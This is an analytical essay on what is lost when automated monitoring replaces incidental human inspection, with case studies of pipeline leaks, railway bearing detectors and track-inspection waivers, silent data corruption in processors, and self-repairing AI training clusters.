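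Small holes also do more damage than their size suggests. In the European data, pinholes, which are less than 2 mm across, released an average of 45 cubic metres (about 12,000 gallons). Ruptures released about eight times as much on average, but a rupture is likely to trigger an alarm and a pinhole may not. Corrosion caused 32 of the 42 pinholes. In the United States, the American Petroleum Institute's *Pipeline Performance Report* lists corrosion as the leading cause of accidents that affect people or the environment, and of the barrels released in them. Slow leaks therefore cause a substantial part of the harm, and people on the ground still have an advantage in finding them.

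### How much of this was incidental inspection

PHMSA's categories do not separate incidental from deliberate inspection. "Local operating personnel, including contractors" covers both an electrician who smells fuel on the way to a broken pump and a technician who finds a leak during a scheduled valve inspection. The form lists patrols and pressure tests separately, so this category excludes some deliberate inspection, but not all of it. Workers who noticed a leak incidentally were therefore the first to detect between 0% and 23% of the 165 releases.

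The public and emergency responders account for another 36% of discoveries. Responders usually arrive because someone has called them, so most of these discoveries were probably made by chance. Adding the workers' share puts chance discovery at 59% at most. But automating maintenance removes only the operator's own workers, and farmers and drivers will still pass the pipe.

The American table may understate how much incidental inspection would be lost, because it excludes the places where staff spend most of their time. Nearly three quarters of the liquid releases in the period (562 of 766) began on the operators' own property or never left it. In Europe, company staff and resources detect most leaks at pump stations and other above-ground installations. Cech and colleagues presume this is because people are there more routinely. An operator that automated a pump station and stopped sending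 people would lose more incidental inspection there than along a buried pipe.

The share of first discoveries also doesn't show how much longer leaks would last without the workers. In the simple model of time to notice, visits come first with probability *vp* / (*vp* + *m*). If visits and monitors each detect leaks at a rate of 0.1 a week, visits come first half the time, and ending them raises the average wait from five weeks to ten. If each detects leaks at a rate of seven a week, the share is the same, but ending visits raises the average wait only from half a day to a day. The accident reports don't show which case applies, because operators record when they identified the release, not when it began. PHMSA could help by asking operators to estimate the start time and to report what the first person to notice was doing there.

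### The case for better instruments

Operators have good reasons to prefer instruments for long stretches of buried pipe. Workers rarely see the pipe, and oil may spread underground before anyone on the surface can smell it. Instruments monitor the pipe between patrols and are most useful for ruptures, where minutes matter. Shaw and colleagues also found that leak detection costs little over its lifetime compared with other pipeline systems. Operators budget over one to five years, which makes it look more expensive than it is, and they tend to choose methods that use the meters they already have.

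Sources disagree about whether pipelines have become safer. API's *Pipeline Excellence Performance Report* (2025) says that accidents on liquid pipelines have fallen by 13% since 2020. Caram (2025), who heads the Pipeline Safety Trust, a campaign group, told Congress that data from the same regulator show no measurable improvement in significant accidents across all types of pipeline over 20 years. Both can be right because they cover different periods and different accidents. Neither claim is evidence about leak detection, which limits a spill only after the pipe has failed.

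The most promising alternative to the volume balance is a sensor outside the pipe. Hernandez of the Texas pipeline regulator explains that a fibre-optic cable laid alongside the pipe can pick up the sound or vibration of escaping liquid. Its sensitivity therefore does not depend on meters at either end of the line. Shaw and colleagues judged that external sensors have the potential to be far faster and more sensitive than any system that relies on flow and pressure inside the pipe, but warned that results depend critically on how engineers design and install the sensors. Adding them to an existing pipeline also requires expensive fieldwork.

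Accident records are not enough to judge how well fibre-optic sensing performs in service. The American categories in the 2012 study do not list it separately, and the European survey groups all automatic systems together. A useful trial would release small, known amounts of liquid without telling the control room when, then compare the cable with the volume balance on detection time and false alarms.

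Shaw and colleagues note that robust engineering calls for at least two detection methods based on entirely separate physical principles. A worker who smells petrol provides one, because the smell does not depend on a flow meter. If an operator withdraws that worker and adds a second calculation based on the same meters, one faulty meter can make both calculations wrong. An external sensor is a closer replacement for detecting leaks, but it will not detect a digger parked beside the pipe.

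## Railways: replacing the train crew's view and the track inspector's walk

American freight railways have twice used sensors to replace people who watched the train or the track. In the 1980s they began removing the crew who rode at the back of each train and came to rely on trackside detectors to find overheating wheel bearings. Since 2018 they have sought permission to send inspectors along the track less often, because equipment mounted on trains can measure the track's shape. An accident in 2023 tested the bearing detectors. The dispute over track inspection has produced counts of what people and machines each found on the same railway, which are a rarer kind of evidence.

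### The caboose and the bearing detector

Until the 1980s, most American freight trains ended with a caboose, a small car for part of the crew. They were on board to handle paperwork, switches and brakes, and between those jobs they looked along the train for smoke, sparks, loose loads and dragging parts. Railways replaced the caboose with a box on the last car that continuously radios the brake-line pressure to the locomotive. The box does one of the crew's jobs, but it cannot detect smoke.

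Trackside detectors took over part of the watching. Each axle turns in a bearing at either end. A failing bearing gets hotter, and in the worst case the end of the axle breaks off. A detector works like this:

1. As the train passes, an infrared sensor beside the rail measures the heat coming from the outside of each bearing.
2. The system subtracts the air temperature. A healthy bearing is typically 20–25°F warmer than the air, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report* (2024).
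3. It compares the difference with preset thresholds. A very hot bearing triggers an automatic radio message to the crew, while a moderately hot one may produce only a notice to an analyst in an office.

The detector checks every bearing on both sides of the train, even in fog and darkness, and can find one that is hot but not yet smoking, which a caboose crew could hardly do. But it takes only one brief reading of each bearing, and heat from a burning bearing can take a while to reach the outside of the axle (Fortune, 2024). No federal standards covered where to place detectors or when they should raise an alarm, so the railways decided for themselves. A lower alarm threshold catches failing bearings earlier but also stops more sound trains.

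### East Palestine

In February 2023, a Norfolk Southern train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, and flammable liquid from a punctured tank car probably started the fire that followed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that a bearing on the 23rd car had overheated until the axle separated.

At Salem, the bearing measured 103°F above the air temperature. The previous detector had recorded a much smaller rise, too small for any alarm. Nineteen miles later, the East Palestine detector recorded 253°F and radioed a warning to the crew. By then the engineer was already slowing the train for a red signal, and the bearing had failed or was about to.

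The Vindicator (2024), an Ohio newspaper, reported that, according to the NTSB, the bearing was already on fire at Salem. A fire is much hotter than 103°F above the air temperature, so the detector should in theory have raised a critical alarm. Instead, the detector's reading was too low, and it sent a non-critical alarm to the office analyst rather than the crew. The NTSB concluded that if the crew had known about the fire, they could have stopped the train before the bearing failed completely.

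After the accident, the six biggest railways promised to install detectors an average of 15 miles apart and to stop any train with a bearing more than 170°F above the air temperature. Fortune judged that neither measure would have changed the outcome. The readings of 103°F and 253°F support this for the new threshold, because only the latter exceeds 170°F and so the same detector would have raised the alarm. Detectors could also average 15 miles apart and still have a 19-mile gap between two of them.

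An extra detector between the two towns might have helped. If the measured temperature had risen evenly, it would have passed 170°F about eight and a half miles after Salem, and a detector anywhere in the next ten miles would have stopped the train. But it may not have risen evenly, since a bearing that was already burning had measured only 103°F.

### Would a crew at the rear have seen it?

A train travelling at 45 miles an hour takes about 25 minutes to get from Salem to East Palestine. The bearing burned in the dark for all that time, with no detector to measure it. Smoke and sparks drift back towards where a caboose would have been. Anyone who saw the fire from there could have radioed the engineer or applied the brakes without waiting for an analyst to interpret a detector reading.

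However, the train had about 150 cars, so a caboose would have been well over a mile behind the burning one. Its crew could have seen along the train only where the track curved the right way. The locomotive crew were much closer and did not know about the fire, although they had less reason to look back and the smoke was blowing away from them. Caboose crews' reputation for spotting hot bearings also dates partly from a time when many bearings contained oily packing that smoked as it overheated. Modern sealed bearings give less of this warning.

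A rear crew would have had a real chance of seeing the fire, but nobody knows how likely it was. Researchers could estimate this by putting a lamp and a smoke generator on one car of a long train at night and counting how many observers at the rear report them. Even a high detection rate would not justify bringing back the caboose, because the railway would have to pay for a rear crew on every train to catch a rare failure. It might justify a rear-mounted camera, or a rule requiring moderately hot bearings to be reported to the train's crew as well as to the office.

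One accident also can't show whether replacing the caboose was a mistake overall. Like the pipeline records, accident reports leave out most of the bearings that detectors caught and a rear crew would have missed.

### What each kind of track inspection can find

Track inspection is deliberate, but it covers much more than a measurement does. Federal rules require inspectors to look at the busier and faster freight lines twice a week, on foot or from a vehicle moving slowly enough for them to see the track properly. An inspector checking the rails will also see a blocked drain or a fallen tree.

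The measuring equipment records track geometry, the position of the rails. The main quantities are gauge (the distance between the rails), alignment (how straight they are), crosslevel (the difference in height between them), profile (how level they are) and warp (how quickly the crosslevel changes along the track). Older systems need a dedicated crew, but newer ones use optical and motion sensors on an ordinary train to measure all the track it covers.

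*BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration* (Smith, 2024) quotes a letter in which the regulator listed what this equipment cannot detect directly. The table combines that list with descriptions of other technologies from *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023), a Federal Railroad Administration report to Congress.

| Condition | Geometry equipment | Visual inspector | Other machines |
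|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the rails | Yes, including small changes | Larger faults, with hand tools | Not needed |
| Crossties and joints | No | Yes | Cameras with image recognition |
| Switches and crossings | No | Yes | Cameras, in part |
| Stone bed under the track | Only if the rails move | Surface only | Ground-penetrating radar |
| Drainage and vegetation | No | Yes | Laser scanning of the surroundings |
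| Cracks inside the rail | No | No | Ultrasonic testing |

The agency told Congress that no combination of these technologies could detect every defect listed in its rules. It also warned that cameras, radar and similar systems had not yet proved as accurate or reliable as the required visual inspections. Image recognition may have improved since 2023, but the waivers railways have obtained since then are based on geometry measurement, not cameras.

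Some of the disagreement comes from treating all automated inspection as one thing. BNSF, one of the largest American freight railways, told a court that its equipment finds internal defects in the rails, but those are found by ultrasonic testing, which federal rules already require separately. The Gazette reported that the track workers' union lists cracked rails among the faults that automated inspection misses. Geometry equipment does miss these, but a railway that also runs ultrasonic tests can find many of them.

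Each side also claims that its method finds trouble earlier. In its petition to the regulator, quoted in *Trains*, the railways' trade association argued that visual inspection catches defects only once they are visible, while measurements can reveal a developing problem. The Transportation Trades Department claims in *Transportation Labor Opposes Rail Industry's Dangerous Push to Weaken Track Inspections* (2025) that machines detect only defects, while inspectors see problems before they become defects. Each is probably right about different faults. Repeated measurements can show a gauge slowly widening before anyone could see it, and an inspector can see a blocked drain before the wet ground lets the rails sink.

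### Two sets of defect counts

BNSF's best-known figures are that automated inspection found 4.54 defects per 100 miles and manual inspection found 0.01, a ratio of about 450 to 1. Smith (2023), in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration*, the court's first ruling on the railway's request, attributes these figures to BNSF's own observations. BMWED, the track workers' union, uses counts from documents that BNSF and Union Pacific filed with the regulator, which show that people found at least 10 times as many defects as machines did.

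| | BNSF | Union Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| All defects found by inspectors | 7,142 | 645 |
| Geometry defects found by inspectors | 156 | 16 |
| Defects found by automated inspection | 719 | 35 |

The two results conflict less than they seem to. About 98% of what inspectors found on each railway was not a geometry defect, so geometry equipment would have missed it. If the automated finds were all geometry defects, as they should have been, the equipment found nearly five times as many geometry defects as inspectors did on BNSF and about twice as many on Union Pacific.

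BNSF's figure of 0.01 can hardly include every kind of defect. If the union's count covers one month, the period the regulator asked for, and inspectors covered all of BNSF's roughly 24,000 miles twice a week, they found about 3.4 defects per 100 miles inspected, but only 0.08 geometry defects.

Counting defects found per mile inspected also makes frequent inspection look less effective than it is. Suppose one new geometry defect appears each week on 100 miles of track, and both methods find every defect. Inspectors who come twice a week find half a defect per trip on average, while a measuring car that comes once a month finds more than four. The car appears almost nine times as good, although neither method missed anything. This effect is too small to explain a ratio of 450, but it could explain much of a ratio of five.

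The regulator's own measuring cars provide better evidence that people miss geometry defects. The cars surveyed 188,146 miles in the first 11 months of 2024 and recorded 8,452 geometry exceptions, or about 4.5 per 100 miles, according to a presentation by the Federal Railroad Administration (2024). An exception is a reading outside the permitted limits, and some turn out to be measurement errors. But most of this track was subject to the full schedule of visual inspections at the time, and the data did not come from a railway that wanted a waiver.

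On BNSF, the machines' lead in finding geometry defects did not extend to the most serious ones. According to the union's data, inspectors found at least 42 defects that would require trains to slow down by at least two speed classes, while the machines found 10. Inspectors may have found more because they came more often and reached fast-growing defects first.

The union's headline claim is that automated inspection can detect only 26% of track defects. SMART-TD (2025), another rail union, explained such a figure by saying that inspectors learn to find 27 types of defect and the machines can detect about 27% of those types. Seven of the 27 types would be 26%. This is a share of defect types, with rare and common types counted equally, and not a share of actual defects or derailments. The share of defects was much lower in BMWED's own counts, where about 98% of those its members found were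 outside the machines' range.

None of these counts measures danger. Geometry faults caused accidents that cost the larger railways more than $191.6 million in damage between 2014 and 2023, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's proposed rule, *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024). A fair comparison of the two methods would also need the same figure for rotten ties, broken joints and faulty switches, and the chance that each method finds a fault before a train derails on it.

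### What the test programmes tested

Unions and railways agree that measuring equipment is useful, and railways may run it as often as they like. The two sides disagree about whether it makes some visual inspections unnecessary. A proper test would therefore run the equipment everywhere and cut visual inspections on only some of the track.

From 2018, the regulator approved test programmes in which six large railways increased automated measurements and planned to reduce visual inspections in stages. The programmes ran for between 18 and 32 months. CSX never went below the required two visual inspections a week, and the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) wrote in its later decision letter that the same was true of several of the railways. Results from these railways show the benefit of adding automated measurements, but not what is lost when people inspect the track less often.

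GoRail (2025), an industry campaign group, credits the programmes with reducing geometry defects on main track, by over 90% in some instances. More measurement would reduce geometry defects whether or not visual inspections were necessary. The same problem affects the Federal Railroad Administration's (2021) statement that no derailments related to track geometry had occurred on any test territory, because these are the derailments that the extra equipment was best able to prevent.

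Norfolk Southern's 18-month test offers more relevant evidence because it did reduce some visual checks. Railway Supply, a trade publication, reports that the company saw improvements even in areas that the automated system could not detect. Railways argue that inspectors who spend less time on routine patrols can concentrate on switches, joints and places flagged by the measurements. If inspectors did this, they could have found more problems with fewer inspections. Independent confirmation would make this the strongest part of the railways' case, but the argument depends on the railway using the saved time for other inspections.

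### The courts and the burden of proof

BNSF was the first railway to turn its test into a lasting arrangement. In January 2021 the regulator let it replace some visual inspections on about 6,000 miles of track, including its main route from Chicago to Los Angeles. BNSF then asked to add 4,717 miles. The regulator refused in March 2022 because an advisory committee of railways, unions and others was still trying to agree on a policy.

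A federal appeals court overturned that refusal in 2023 for lack of reasoning. The regulator refused again, arguing among other things that BNSF had not shown that a wider waiver would improve safety. In June 2024 the court ruled that this was the wrong test, since the law requires only that a waiver be in the public interest and "consistent with railroad safety". It ordered the regulator to grant the expansion. By then the committee had given up without agreement.

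The court correctly saw that the choice was between automated inspection with all the visual inspections and automated inspection with fewer, but it did not settle which is safer. Smith relied on the earlier waiver's apparent success, the regulator's failure to explain itself, and wording that seemed to promise BNSF an expansion. Judge Graves agreed that the refusal was unjustified but dissented from the order to grant the waiver, which he thought gave too little weight to the agency's expertise in safety. Because there was little evidence on reduced inspections, the burden of proof mattered a great deal. A railway that had to prove an improvement might have waited years for the data, but under the court's test it could begin reducing inspections before it had the data.

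### The waiver of December 2025

In October 2024 the regulator proposed requiring railways to measure track geometry at least three times a year, and described the measuring equipment as "not a substitute for visual track inspections". Fourteen months later, it allowed railways to partly substitute the equipment for visual inspections, though the Association of American Railroads had asked for a much larger substitution.

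| | Railways' request | Regulator's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections, previously twice a week | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Geometry measurements | Monthly | At least monthly |
| Time to deal with a geometry defect | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to deal with a serious geometry defect | 48 hours | Immediately |

The time limits start once a qualified person has checked the reading. Trains may have to run more slowly until someone repairs the defect.

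Halving the number of visual inspections doubles the average delay in detecting defects that only an inspector can find. The table below assumes evenly spaced inspections and defects that can start at any time.

| Visual inspections | Average delay if inspectors always notice | If they notice half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Twice a week | 1.75 days | 5.25 days |
| Once a week | 3.5 days | 10.5 days |
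| Twice a month | 7.6 days | 22.8 days |

A few more days probably matter little for a crosstie that rots over years, but they could matter for a joint coming apart under heavy trains. Norfolk Southern has said it will continue special inspections after major storms and floods, which should catch some of the sudden damage that weekly inspections would find late.

To keep the waiver, a railway must have no more than 2.0 geometry defects and 0.1 serious ones per 100 miles measured. If it exceeds either limit, it must return to the old inspection schedule until the figures improve. The 2.0 limit is less than half the rate of exceptions that the regulator's cars recorded in 2024, so the condition gives railways a good reason to maintain track geometry, though the two counts may not be fully comparable.

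But these limits cover only what the machines measure. If inspectors came half as often and the number of defective joints doubled, neither figure would necessarily change, and the old schedule would not automatically return. The regulator can still pause or cancel the waiver if it sees a safety problem. Railways must report defects found by inspectors as well as machines, and must notify the regulator of every derailment on the affected track within 24 hours. This protection depends on somebody reading the reports and noticing a trend, whereas the geometry limits take effect automatically.

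The regulator also wrote that it needed data to confirm the railways' claims that the change would reveal defects earlier, reduce injuries to inspectors and make operations more efficient. Fewer trips along the track should reduce inspectors' exposure to moving trains, but it wants figures that connect inspections to injuries. Collecting such data is voluntary, however, and no condition requires railways to use the saved time to inspect switches more closely.

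### The first year

Union Pacific started using the waiver on 29 March 2026 on about 2,200 miles of track. BNSF followed on its southern network on 5 April and planned to add its northern network in July, for a total of almost 24,000 miles. BMWED says it has confirmation that both railways cut visual inspections to once a week where the waiver had taken effect. CSX planned to start on 1 July, according to a union announcement reported in *US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver* (World Socialist Web Site, 2026). A bill in Congress, the Secure Tracks Act, would write the twice-weekly requirement into law.

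Derailments will attract attention but may be hard to interpret. Norfolk Southern's track through Altoona, Pennsylvania, came under the waiver on 2 August. Trains derailed just west of the city on 11 August and 23 October, and there had been two other derailments earlier in the year. The company told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using automated ones in addition (*Norfolk Southern*, 2026). Fewer inspections therefore cannot explain the derailments.

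The number of defects that inspectors find each month may not reveal a problem either. A rotten tie that nobody sees this week will still be rotten next week, so inspectors could find as many defects as before, but later, when they are worse. The severity of defects when they are found would be a better measure. The regulator requires measurements for each reported defect and an annual comparison of the track's condition before and after the change, which could show severity for at least some types of defect.

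BMWED argues that the railways' first submissions are too incomplete for outsiders to check, and that combining very different lines into large groups could hide the deterioration of a single line. BNSF uses two groups, north and south. Comparing similar lines, half inspected visually once a week and half twice, would show the effect of the missing inspection much more clearly. The waiver does not require this comparison, but a railway could make it by keeping some lines on the old schedule.

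## Faulty processors and AI training clusters that restart themselves

A faulty processor may show no sign of its fault, unlike a rotten crosstie, which a railway inspector can see. It can return a wrong result without signalling an error, which is called silent data corruption. The program then continues with the wrong result, and the computer's logs look normal. This can happen because some parts of a chip have no circuit that checks their results.

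### From missing files to a faulty core

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at Facebook, now Meta, that began with missing files. A program spread over many computers decompressed stored files on request. It first calculated each file's size and skipped any with a size of zero. The calculation occasionally gave zero for a file that had contents, so the program never wrote that file to the output database, and an application that needed it failed.

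Several teams of engineers logged every step and narrowed the problem to one computer, whose own logs showed no errors. The error was intermittent when the program ran several tasks in parallel, but consistent when it ran one at a time. Core 59, one of the processor's many calculating units, always gave the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, though it correctly gave 142 for 1.1⁵². To find the faulty instruction, the engineers extracted 430,000 lines of machine-level code and reduced them to a 60-line test that reproduced the error. They then used the test to identify more faulty machines.

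They found the defect while looking for lost files, much as Stoll found an intruder while balancing accounts. If they had just rerun the job on another computer, they would probably have recovered the files and left the faulty core in use.

Google engineers Hochschild, Govindaraju and colleagues (2021) reported the same kind of defect that year in *Cores that don't count*, and called the affected cores "mercurial". The cores had passed the manufacturer's tests, and a small change to a program could make it much more or less reliable on them. Such cores are extremely rare, but Google has enough servers to see the disruption repeatedly and recognise it as a distinct problem. A company with a few dozen servers might see it once and blame its own software.

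Earlier researchers had concentrated on errors caused by cosmic rays and assumed about one fault per million devices in their models. In *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild*, Dixit, Boyle and colleagues (2022) put the rate of silent corruption at about one per thousand devices.

### Screening the fleet

Meta now tests for these defects on purpose, mainly with two tools. Fleetscanner runs calculations with known answers on machines that are out of service for another reason, such as a software upgrade or a repair, before they go back to work. Ripple runs much shorter tests alongside a machine's normal work. Dixit and colleagues compared the two on one family of processor defects, using about three years of data.

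| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| When it runs | During maintenance | During normal work |
| Length of a test | Minutes | Less than a second |
| Share of detected faults it can find | 93% | 77% |
| Share that only this tool can find | 23% | 7% |
| Time to find the 70% that both can find | About 6 months | About 15 days |

Fleetscanner's longer tests can put more strain on a chip, while Ripple catches some faults that appear only when a processor keeps switching between tests and ordinary work. Fleetscanner had used about four billion seconds (127 years) of machine time, which is little for a fleet of millions, but its tests also lengthen most maintenance jobs. Ripple's main drawback is the engineering work it requires. Its tests share processors with live services and can slow them down, so Meta had to tune the tests for each type of work.

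The percentages in the table are shares of the faults that at least one tool found, so they leave out any that both missed. We can roughly estimate how many both missed with a method biologists use to estimate animal populations. Ripple found 70 of Fleetscanner's 93 faults, or about 75%. If it also found 75% of the faults that Fleetscanner missed, the seven it found imply a total of about nine, so both tools missed about two. This is probably an underestimate, because Ripple's tests are adapted from Fleetscanner's, so the two tools are likely to miss the same faults.

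A processor that passes its tests may still be faulty. Dixit and colleagues explain that a faulty one might multiply 3 by 5 correctly but return 10 for 3 times 4, and nobody can test every pair of numbers. Whether a fault appears also depends on heat, voltage and age. Dixit's team ran the same sequence of calculations on one device every day, and it failed only after six months.

Testing therefore needs to be frequent as well as thorough. According to Meta (2022), each machine underwent maintenance testing about every 180 days, so an average of 90 days passed between a new fault and the next test. Meta (2025) reports an interval of 45 to 60 days, which cuts that average to 30 days or less.

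Meta has also added Hardware Sentinel, which analyses the errors that ordinary programs cause when they crash or misbehave, and looks for clusters on one core. It runs no tests, and Meta reports that it outperforms the testing methods by 41%. Of the three tools, it is the closest to automated incidental inspection, but it works only if a program raises an error. Core 59 returned a plausible zero and the decompression program kept running, so Hardware Sentinel might have had nothing to analyse.

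### How a training run repairs itself

Training a large language model is especially vulnerable to faulty hardware because thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation, work on every step together. Each GPU calculates a gradient, which describes how the model's internal numbers should change to fit that GPU's share of the data. The GPUs combine their gradients, update the model and start the next step, so one dead GPU can stop all the others.

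The best-known example is Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) cites Meta's figure of one interruption every 2.78 hours, or about 466 over 54 days. Meta attributed more than 66% of the interruptions to hardware failures. It attributed six to silent data corruption, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei et al., 2025). If one device in a thousand were defective, a cluster of that size would contain about 16 defective GPUs, although screening would have removed some of them beforehand.

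An operator can't have a person diagnose a fault every three hours while 16,000 GPUs wait. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, therefore built ByteRobust, a self-maintaining system for its training clusters. Wan and colleagues describe how it responds to a fault:

1. Software on each machine checks the network, GPUs and operating system every few seconds. It also follows the training itself, for example watching for a fivefold jump in the loss, the measure of the model's error.
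2. If a check clearly points to one machine, ByteRobust stops the run and replaces that machine with a spare that has already passed its own tests.
3. If no machine stands out, it tests the GPUs and the connections between them.
4. If every test passes, it treats the fault as temporary and restarts the run.
5. If the run fails again, it removes recent changes to the training code.
6. If that doesn't help, it repeats part of the training on small groups of machines to find a faulty one.

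After each repair, the run resumes from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and its training state. ByteRobust can save a checkpoint at every step while slowing training by less than 1%, so a restart loses little work.

The last step takes two rounds. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, and machine 13 is faulty. In the first round, ByteRobust divides them into groups of four consecutive numbers, and the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. In the second, it groups machines whose numbers leave the same remainder when divided by six, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failed groups. The method assumes that one machine is at fault and that the error appears again during the replay.

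Some training runs hang without an error message. ByteRobust then compares what every process is doing. If most are at the same point in the program and a few are not, it removes the whole group of machines that the outliers share. In a run on 9,600 GPUs, this typically means removing eight machines when only one or two are faulty. Wan and colleagues accept this because finding the exact faulty machines would keep thousands of healthy GPUs idle.

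This automation is much faster than what it replaced. ByteRobust detects a lost GPU in ten seconds, whereas the training software takes about ten minutes to time out. Before ByteRobust could handle hangs, the engineers once spent more than an hour and a half diagnosing one by hand. With ByteRobust, a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time training. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) extends the approach to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model produces answers and learns from their scores. Its system, RobustRL, restarts only the part of the process that failed and keeps the answers already in progress.

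ByteRobust also deals with faults that people introduce. Over one month, its largest jobs crashed 62 times because programs tried to use memory they weren't allowed to access. Engineers' code caused 41 of these crashes, and the hardware or supporting software caused the rest. The symptom was the same either way, so an engineer who went straight to the machine would usually have looked in the wrong place.

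### Wrong answers that count as training

The 97% figure measures how long the run kept going, so time a GPU spends producing wrong gradients counts as productive. Meta calls this an "illusion of progress".

Silent corruption sometimes becomes obvious because a wrong calculation produces a NaN ("not a number"), a value that computers use for meaningless results. Any calculation that uses a NaN normally produces another, so NaNs soon spread through the cluster and halt the run. Restarting from a checkpoint works only until the same GPU produces another NaN. In the other common case, the wrong gradient looks like an ordinary number, and the other GPUs use it. Meta warns that the effects can take weeks or months to appear.

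Ma and colleagues studied how real defects affect training. A cloud company gave them 15 machines that had failed its tests for silent corruption. They trained the same model on each of these machines and on a healthy one. The software they used made every healthy machine produce identical results, so any difference had to come from the defect.

On one of the machines, almost 3% of the values from one type of calculation were wrong, while three others made no errors in that experiment. The errors usually changed the gradient only slightly, and in the worst case by about 5% of its size. During longer training, the loss stayed close to normal while the model's internal numbers drifted away from the correct ones. An engineer watching the loss curve, the usual indicator of a run's health, would have seen little sign of the problem. When the researchers gave already trained models further training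 on these machines, most performed about as well as models trained on a healthy machine, but some runs had sudden jumps in the loss that could ruin the model.

Some of the 15 machines were healthy at first and started failing tests only after they had been used for training. The cloud company can test a machine only when no customer is using it, so a run that occupies the same machines for months also keeps the company from inspecting them. Self-repair makes this worse in one respect, because the customer has fewer reasons to return machines when a run restarts smoothly.

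Tests after a failure are unreliable too. Wan and colleagues report that Nvidia's standard diagnostic tool catches only 70% of silent corruption in their clusters. ByteRobust takes an average of 71 minutes to repair a run that has produced NaNs, compared with ten seconds for a GPU memory error. In one earlier case, engineers needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the faulty machines. The diagnostic tool has also slowed training down by removing a setting that locked the GPUs' speed.

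Newer methods try to catch the error during training. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into small language models and found that some did much more lasting damage than others. The most damaging were in the calculations that work out which earlier words are relevant to the current one. Their system repeats those calculations and adds checks that need less computation elsewhere, which lengthens training by 1.65% to 6.76%. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) look for suspicious updates to the model and repeat the latest step if they find one. Both teams tested models with at most 1.3 billion parameters, or adjustable internal numbers, less than a three-hundredth of the number in the largest Llama 3 model.

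Repeating a step protects the model but leaves a defective GPU in place. If the repeat runs on the same GPU, it may give the same wrong answer, as core 59 did every time. Meta describes a more robust approach, in which other machines repeat randomly chosen steps. If the results differ, the run is stopped and the machines involved are replaced and investigated. This requires more computing power and major changes to the training process.

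### When a restart hides the cause

A restart can mask a fault without fixing it, and it usually destroys evidence by clearing the program memory that an engineer would have examined. A faulty machine that is replaced may return to a shared pool, where another team gets it.

Memory leaks show how this can go on for months. A program with a memory leak keeps taking memory without releasing it. Suppose it leaks 1% of the machine's memory every hour. It would crash after about four days, but if the operator restarts it every night to install updates, it never leaks more than a quarter of the memory and nobody notices. If traffic then rises fivefold and the leak grows with it, the program runs out of memory after 20 hours, before the nightly restart.

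In 19 of ByteDance's large training runs, a plain restart resolved 22.7% of failures. ByteRobust restarts a run this way only after its tests have found nothing, so the cause of these failures remained unknown. Wan and colleagues attribute them to temporary problems such as an unstable network link, which is probably right for most. But a GPU that miscalculates only on certain numbers could also pass the tests and work normally after a restart.

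OpenAI has published a detailed example of how automatic replacement can hide a bad processor. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes a series of crashes in Rockset, a database that helps ChatGPT search users' documents and conversations. Rockset keeps several copies of the part that answers queries, so the crashes had little effect on users. The engineers investigated anyway because they treat every crash as a bug to fix.

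They first examined a few core dumps, which are copies of a program's memory at the moment it crashed. Neither they nor ChatGPT found an explanation that fitted the evidence. They also ruled out faulty hardware, because the crashes had occurred in several regions and on several types of machine. This was a mistake, since the crashes came from two unrelated faults with similar symptoms.

They made progress once they looked at all the crashes together instead of one at a time. ChatGPT wrote a script that extracted the key details from every core dump Rockset had produced in the past year and sorted the crashes by type. One group of crashes came entirely from a single region and had a clear start date. These crashes had happened on several virtual machines (simulated computers that share physical ones), all running on the same physical computer, whose processor sometimes corrupted a value. OpenAI's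 control software usually discarded old virtual machines and requested new ones, so the faulty computer kept appearing under new names and no single virtual machine built up a suspicious record.

The engineers took the computer out of service and the crashes stopped. They spent several weeks trying to make it fail under stress and never succeeded, so ordinary screening might well have passed it. The evidence that it was faulty came from the saved core dumps and from the crashes stopping after they removed it.

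The other group of crashes came from an 18-year-old bug in libunwind, a library that helps programs recover from errors. While libunwind restored a program's previous state, an interruption during a gap of about a ten-billionth of a second could overwrite the data it needed. Rockset interrupted its programs about 100 times per second of processor time, so each recovery had roughly a one-in-100-million chance of crashing. An overloaded machine could perform 10,000 recoveries a second, enough to cause a crash nearly every three hours. Across all its machines, OpenAI was seeing more than a dozen a day. Automatic restarts could have kept Rockset running with this bug indefinitely, and other users of libunwind would not have received the fix that OpenAI sent to the project.

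### Keeping evidence, counting repairs and stopping

The simplest way to keep repairs from hiding faults is to save the evidence before restarting. OpenAI changed Rockset's crash report to include the contents of the processor's registers, which hold the values it is working on. Engineers can now recognise a similar hardware fault from the logs, without a full core dump.

In a training cluster, the operator can keep a suspect machine as evidence. When one of ByteDance's runs hung, ByteRobust removed six machines and restarted training with spares. Several days of stress testing in the background then showed that two of the six had defective GPU cores. Fast repair therefore need not prevent diagnosis, provided that somebody has time to test the removed machines and they stay out of use until then.

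Operators also need to count repairs for each physical part, over months and across jobs. OpenAI now usually reuses virtual machines instead of discarding them, which makes a bad computer easier to spot. A sensible limit on repairs depends on how often repeats happen by chance. Suppose a cluster of 1,200 machines has 30 unexplained failures in a month, each traced to one machine. If the failures are random, there is about a 30% chance that some machine will have two, but only about a 0.3% chance that one will have three. Two failures are a reason to test a machine, and three are a strong reason to remove it.

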